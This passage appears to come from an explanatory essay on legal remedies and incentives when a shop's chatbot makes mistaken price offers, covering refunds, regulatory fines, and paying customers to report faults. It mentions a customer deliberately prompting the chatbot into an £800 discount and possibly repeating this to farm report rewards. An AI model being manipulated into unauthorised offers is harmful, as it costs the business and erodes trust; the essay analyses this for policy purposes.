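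A company loses its incentive to fix its software if every error is so absurd that every customer notices it. A shop whose software made only obvious mistakes, such as absurd £10 prices, could cancel all the orders and carry on as before, with only some refunds and annoyed customers to deal with. The remedy is to forgive a fault once but not indefinitely, which is roughly the effect of Article 8. Regulators can also fine a company that keeps advertising prices it won't honour, without giving anything to the people who tried to exploit those prices.

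Another problem with the argument from incentives is that it supports making the company pay but gives no reason to pay Ben in particular. The money could go to charity, as it did in the baseball card case, and the company would have just as much reason to be careful.

Letting people keep what they knowingly take would also encourage more of it. Dev spent an hour, valued at £12, to get an £800 discount. If courts enforced such deals, the shop might face fifty bad offers a month instead of five. It would probably remove the chatbot, and Ann could no longer ask about returns at midnight.

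A company can pay customers to report faults. At £20 each, five reports a month would cost £100. The shop would still need the automatic check, because customers can report a bad offer only after the chatbot has made it. The shop should also pay only for the first report of each fault, or Dev could keep prompting the chatbot to make bad offers and collect a reward for each one.
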